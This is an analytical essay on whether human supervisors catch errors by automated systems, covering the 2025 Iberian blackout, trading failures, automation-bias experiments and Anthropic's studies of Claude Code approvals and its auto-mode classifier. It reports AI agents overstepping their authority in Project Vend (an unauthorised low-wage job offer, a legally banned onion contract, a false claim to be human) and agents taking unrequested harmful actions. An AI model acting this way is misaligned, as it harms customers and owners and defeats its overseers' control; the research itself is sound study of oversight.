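On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power too quickly for anyone in a control room to prevent it. Grid operators keep voltage steady partly by managing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Large power plants can adjust how much they absorb as conditions change, while shunt reactors absorb a fixed amount when connected. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected these reactors manually.

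ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page report. In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnected lines, which ended the swings but also raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some reactors while the swings were pulling the voltage down.

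The voltage began to rise quickly at 12:32. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected then, and operators couldn't connect the rest in time. At 12:32:57 the high voltage triggered the protective shutdown of a transformer in Granada, which disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more plants. Within 24 seconds of the transformer's shutdown, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

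Automatic load shedding worked as designed but didn't help, because it responds to falling frequency and the underlying problem was high voltage. According to a section of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this episode didn't qualify. Power was out for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to about 17 hours in parts of Spain, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

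The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, disputes that it was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly, but that such equipment can't make up for power plants that fail to adjust to voltage changes as the rules require. After the European report appeared, Red Eléctrica (2026) said the report showed no breach or conduct by the company that could have caused the blackout.

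The panel found serious problems at the power plants. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have and faced no financial penalty for it. Renewable plants kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, as Spanish rules then provided, so they didn't respond to voltage. Many plants also had protection settings that didn't meet the requirements, and some disconnected too early. But pv magazine reads the report as dividing responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the plants and the regulations. The magazine adds that operators couldn't see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the plants supplied. The panel assigned no legal liability.

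If Red Eléctrica is right about the reactors, even a very fast operator might have failed once the voltage began to climb. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but these would have had to be arranged beforehand. The panel recommends that reactors connect automatically, that operators be able to see their reserves in real time, and that Spain lower its maximum voltage from 435 to 420 kilovolts to leave more room before plants disconnect. These recommendations are voluntary. If grid operators follow the one on reactors, people will choose the voltage at which a reactor connects rather than decide when to connect it.

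### How much time people had

| Case | What was mainly missing | Time available | What else was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A way to stop: no procedure for halting the router | 45 minutes | Information about where the trades came from |
| North America, 2003 | Information | About an hour after the first line touched a tree | Penalties for ignoring the standards |
| Citigroup | Attention | 14 minutes | A hard block on the basket's total value |
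| Robodebt | Legal authority | More than four years | Officials who acted on legal advice |
| Compound | The power to intervene | Over a week | A review that caught the error |
| Iberia, 2025 | Time | 24 seconds after the transformer shut down | Reactive power, and a view of the shortage |

The categories overlap, and another reader could classify some cases differently. Knight's staff might have stopped the router sooner if they had known which system was sending the orders. How much time operators had in Iberia depends on the starting point. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage changes to 10:30, so operators had two hours to prepare, even though they had only seconds to respond.

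Still, the speed of the machines explains only part of these failures. In every case except Iberia, somebody had at least several minutes but needed a rule, a working alarm, a readable warning, a lawful formula or a pause button, all of which organisations can provide in advance. Several remedies also left less to a person's judgment in the moment. Citigroup added a hard block, Knight's consultant had to examine how its capital limits could stop orders automatically, and the Iberian panel wants reactors to switch automatically.

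### What carries over to AI

Most of these failures involved ordinary software. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to do on a pocket calculator, and Knight's router followed instructions that programmers had written years earlier. None of the investigations attributed the failure to a system that had learned its behaviour from data. The cases therefore provide no evidence of how often such a system would misread its instructions or try to get around its limits.

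Many of the weaknesses don't depend on how a program reaches its decisions. An AI agent that orders repairs can overspend if nobody has connected the budget to its orders, as Knight's router did with its $2 million account. The manager supervising it can stop reading its warnings. The agent can also apply an unlawful rule to tenants even if its calculations are correct.

AI could make some of these problems harder to solve. Investigators could explain Knight's loss by reading the old code, which would do the same thing if it ran again. A learning system may not repeat its mistake in a test, so its owner needs a record of what it did and what information it had. An agent allowed to answer warning boxes could also dismiss 711 of them faster than a trader could.

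A program could also have done better than the trader by combining all 711 warnings into a single warning that the basket was more than 4,000 times the desk's $100 million warning level. A program that compared the alarm system with readings from the lines might have alerted FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms had stopped. Neither program needs the power to trade or to switch a line.

### What investigated failures can't measure

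Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these six disasters without knowing how many similar systems were in use and how many decisions they made, including those that went well. The disasters also represent different kinds of failure, so they can't show which kind is most common.

Smaller failures often stay private. The public learned the details of Knight's $7.5 million accident in 2011 from the investigation of a loss sixty times larger. The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice describes a mistaken trade in May 2018 that cost Citigroup $2.7 million, but the regulator published it only after the much larger error of 2022. Other firms may have had similar accidents that stayed private because no larger failure followed.

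Successful controls leave even less evidence. Citigroup's automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion basket. If they had stopped all of it, there would probably have been no public notice. The New York desk's hard block had been in place for nine years by then, but the notices don't record whether it had ever stopped a mistaken order. Spanish and French operators ended two episodes of power swings on the day of the blackout, and those would have attracted little attention if the blackout had not followed.

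Investigators also know the outcome, which makes Knight's 97 emails look like an obvious warning. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar messages staff received on days when nothing went wrong. If they received a hundred every morning, it was understandable that they ignored them, and the firm needed a better alert more than it needed more diligent staff. Settlements also affect the record. Citigroup received a 30% discount on both fines for agreeing to settle, which gave it less reason to contest the regulators' account.

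Knight's router had sent orders for years before it caused a $460 million loss in one morning. Clerks doing the same work by hand would have made many more small mistakes, but probably none that cost as much. Comparing the two would require knowing how many orders each handled, how many were wrong and how many errors someone caught in time.

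## Experiments and surveys: can people supervise, and do systems keep to their mandate?

Experiments can show how many errors supervisors catch and miss, because researchers plant the errors themselves. Investigations of failures lack these counts. Researchers can also give a program a budget and instructions, then record where it departs from them. Surveys and usage records cover far more real work, but the people who compile them seldom know which decisions were wrong.

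### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A supervisor makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found both in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, while others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments that were always right. Those without it did better at monitoring.

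Trusting a machine can still make sense for the person relying on it. If a screening program is wrong about one applicant in 100 and each file takes ten minutes to check, a manager spends almost 17 hours, on average, to find one error. Not checking saves her that time, but the applicant is harmed by the uncorrected error.

Many governments nevertheless made human oversight a condition for using algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the supervising these policies require. He also argued that a promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for its errors. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023)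 similarly argued that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that their monitoring prevents harm.

Human oversight works in some settings. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over when an autonomous car got into danger and British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. The same article reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. One likely reason is that a driver can see the danger, whereas a bad loan recommendation looks much like a good one until the borrower stops paying.

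### Professionals who rejected nearly half the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

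Participants were equally likely to follow either system, at a rate of 55% according to an earlier summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The overseers were therefore not simply approving everything, but they rejected fair advice as often as discriminatory advice, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination when they used the generic system. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are discriminatory and an overseer rejects 45% of each kind. She stops 9 of the discriminatory recommendations and lets 11 through, and she also rejects 36 of the 80 fair ones.

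Participants' choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own biases still affected the results. The same power to override that lets people correct a biased program also lets them overrule a fair one because of their own biases.

The researchers interviewed some participants after the experiment. According to the European Commission, these participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews showed that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. So inattention doesn't fully explain the results. A bank employee might study a recommendation carefully and reject it because she expects the loan to lose money, without considering whether the system treats women worse.

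The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because no real applicant lost a job or a loan and no regulator would question the participants about their choices. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single file. An auditor who compared the refusal rates of 1,000 men and 1,000 women might find a pattern that an overseer handling the same files one by one would miss.

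In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested whether people notice such a pattern over time. Their 294 participants acted as hiring managers in 60 decisions. They first decided without AI, then with recommendations that favoured either men or women, and finally without AI again. Some also received counterfactual explanations of the recommendations.

When the candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed the AI 70% of the time. Only eight of the 294 noticed the AI's gender bias. After the AI was gone, participants who had received no explanations kept favouring the gender it had favoured, while those who had received explanations leaned towards the other.

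This matters to an owner who plans to switch off her software and let staff take over, because the manager who steps in may have unknowingly absorbed the program's preferences. The participants were only role-playing as hiring managers, and real recruiters might recover faster. An owner could check for this by comparing her manager's decisions before and after a period with the software.

### One dangerous command per session

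Biased advice is hard to recognise, so a fairer test of attention uses an error that a competent person should spot. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, used to require the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of these approvals with 1,053 paid professional testers.

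The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm that had recruited the testers recorded whether each tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed.

Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks the agent's actions instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published figures allow a full comparison:

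| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier caught alone. The 5% rate late in a session happens to match that of the invented reviewer in the earlier example of formal and real authority. The result is worse than this match suggests, because recognising an obviously dangerous command should be easier than understanding a complicated case.

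The sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but it is less certain that the figure applies outside the study. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and a developer about to lose their own customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to support its commercial decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, which lets them run its agent for longer without interruption.

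Users also need to know how often a classifier blocks safe commands, because one that blocked everything would block 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not report this false alarm rate for the test. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one blocked action, but not how many of those actions were safe.

Records of real work support the test's result, though more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

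Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

In auto mode, the agent acts within preset limits instead of waiting for approval. The user can add rules that the classifier must always enforce, and the agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if someone who reviews two changes a week catches dangerous ones far more reliably than the testers did. The testers' performance declined during the sessions,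 which suggests that volume matters, but they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

### Designs that slow people down

Some screen designs help people notice wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts the habit of accepting a recommendation. One design asked people to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, and another made them wait for its advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a landlord who chose software based on staff preferences might pick the least safe version.

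The timing of a request also seems to matter. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users see a plan before the work begins, and it covers choices they care about. They may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they find more errors. Still, a property manager might give more thought to one repair plan for the month than to 200 separate orders.

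### Lending a bank's money in a simulation

Human supervisors matter less if the system reliably does what its owner wants. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested a general-purpose AI model on a routine banking job. Large payments between banks often go through a real-time gross settlement system, which settles each payment individually and in full. A bank therefore needs enough money on hand to cover each payment as it goes out, and its cash manager chooses which payments to send now and which to hold.

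Suppose a bank has £10 million available and two routine payments of £4 million each to make, with a 30% chance that it will also need to make an urgent payment of £5 million within the hour. If the manager sends both routine payments, she has £2 million left and can't make the urgent one. If she holds one back, she has £6 million and can. Suppose also that the delay costs £200 and failing to make the urgent payment costs £5,000. Sending both then has an expected cost of £1,500 (0.3 × £5,000), which is more than the cost of the delay, so she should hold one back. If the chance of an urgent payment were only 2%, the expected cost would be £100, and she should send both.

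Aldasoro and Desai described payment scenarios to the model, some with sudden shortages of money or competing priorities, and asked what it would do. Without special training, it closely followed the practices of careful cash managers, keeping a reserve while limiting delays. They conclude that banks could automate this kind of routine work.

The experiment tested the model's judgment but not whether it keeps to a mandate, because the model only recommended payments and moved no money. The scenarios also included the information it needed, whereas a real cash manager depends on data that can be wrong or missing. The price feed was down, for example, when Citigroup's trader entered the $444 billion order. An owner would want a further test in which the reported balance was wrong, to see whether the model detected the error or requested help.

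### A shop with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase of an experiment by the company and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. A version of Claude, named Claudius, ran a small shop with real customers and stock in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell goods, particularly tungsten cubes, far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

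Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claudius ran on newer models and could look up each item's cost, keep customer records and search suppliers' websites. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a week. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

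Claudius also had a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. A landlord who used one AI agent to check another would want two that tend to make different mistakes.

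The agents also went outside their authority. Claudius offered an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no power to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum. Both agents were also ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions to be delivered in January when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The onions would have cost $260, so a mandate listing the permitted types of contract would have blocked the deal, but a $500 spending cap would not.

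One limit held because it did not depend on the agent's judgment. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before it bought anything. If Claudius had only been told to ask first, it could still have spent money if it misread or forgot the instruction.

Project Vend had no control group and changed many things at once, including the models, tools and instructions. Employees also gradually grew tired of pressing Claudius for bargains, so some of the improvement may have come from easier customers. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a machine, they again found ways to get free products. Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco to test an AI system with responsibility for the entire operation, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

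Better models don't necessarily stay within their mandate. Claudius made its unauthorised job offer in the second phase, after Anthropic had moved it to newer models.

### Simulated grids

Researchers test experimental agents on simulated power grids because they can't let them make mistakes on a live one. *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (Marot et al., 2022) describes a competition in which AI agents dealt with overloaded lines on a simulated grid. An agent could warn a human operator in advance when it had little confidence in its proposed actions. Each warning used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so an agent that warned about everything soon had none left for a real emergency.

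This design measures whether a program can choose the right moments to ask for help, which a control room needs to know, but not what a human operator would do with the warning. ERCOT expects machine learning to help its operators at critical moments, and it could test that expectation in a training simulator. It could mix a few wrong recommendations with the correct ones and count how many the operators reject, first on a calm day and then in a simulated storm.

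### What firms tell their regulators

The Bank of England and FCA's joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms, 50 of them British banks. Three quarters said they already used AI. The firms reported that 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of that group, or 13% of all uses, were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but a person was supposed to oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

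The 2% is a share of uses, not decisions. A bank might have 50 AI systems, one of which blocks suspicious card payments by itself and makes a million decisions a day. If staff approve the output of the other 49, each of which produces 1,000 results a day, the bank can say that 2% of its uses are fully autonomous, even though that one system makes about 95% of the decisions.

Among the same firms, 46% of those using AI or planning to said they only partly understood their AI technologies, and 34% said they fully understood them. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to outside suppliers, which provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. Suppliers provided 64% of uses in risk and compliance departments, so the staff who are supposed to question a firm's other systems may rely on software they can't fully explain.

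Firms reported responsibility for AI more readily than understanding of it. Of the firms using AI, 84% reported having someone accountable for their approach to it. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, and a warning can be missed as easily when three people are responsible as when no one is. The firms were also describing their own controls to their regulators, so they had a reason to present them favourably, even though the published results were anonymous.

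Respondents to the 2024 survey expected the typical number of AI uses per firm to rise from nine to 21 within three years, so the shares may have changed a good deal. NERC also surveyed its industry for the 2024 white paper that recommended giving operators the final input. A utility can accurately report in a survey that an operator approves every recommendation without knowing how many wrong ones she would accept.

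### What users do over hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records rather than self-reports to analyse how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had completed around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It warns regulators against requiring approval of every action, which it expects would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

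The higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users catch more errors. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), while another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also applied to experienced users, they would be correcting the agent or adding information in about 3% of turns. That would be excellent if the agent went wrong in 3% of turns and poor if it went wrong in 20%, but the records don't show which is closer. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

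The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is similar to an official referring an unusual case to a superior. Older public law assumed that people would do this, but did not assume it of programs. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, though it admits that they may not stop at the right moments.

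Later figures suggest that many users have opted out of approving actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. According to another Anthropic analysis, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the program, so even a short approval request can become a large burden when it appears hundreds of times.

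Software developers are unusual supervisors because they can run a program to see whether it works and can often restore an earlier version. A landlord who refuses an applicant can't find out whether he would have been a good tenant. Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and about half were in software engineering too. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. However, the company used its own model to classify them, and the model sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true share may be lower.

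### Oversight as a role and as a result

When a firm reports that a person is in control, it usually means somebody has the job of approving or monitoring what the system does, whereas an experiment measures whether that person catches errors. A company whose developers approved every command in Claude Code could truthfully report full human oversight, even if the developers noticed as few dangerous commands as the testers did. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't resolve this difference, because it requires that people be able to intervene but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

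Laboratory sessions are too short to show what supervisors learn over years, and they don't show how supervisors behave when their own money or licence is at risk. Anthropic's records together cover years of work, but only with one company's products, and nobody planted errors in the sessions where experienced users monitored instead of approving. The company argues for monitoring over approval, and there is good evidence that approval fails, but the evidence that monitoring succeeds is much weaker.

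An organisation could test how well its supervisors catch errors by planting harmless ones in their real work. The manager of the 200 flats handles 400 approvals a month, and the owner could add four false invoices to them, with a safeguard to prevent payment. If she caught 40 of the 48 planted over a year, the owner could estimate that she catches between 70% and 91% of such errors. The manager should know about the tests, and knowing would probably make her read the real invoices more carefully too.
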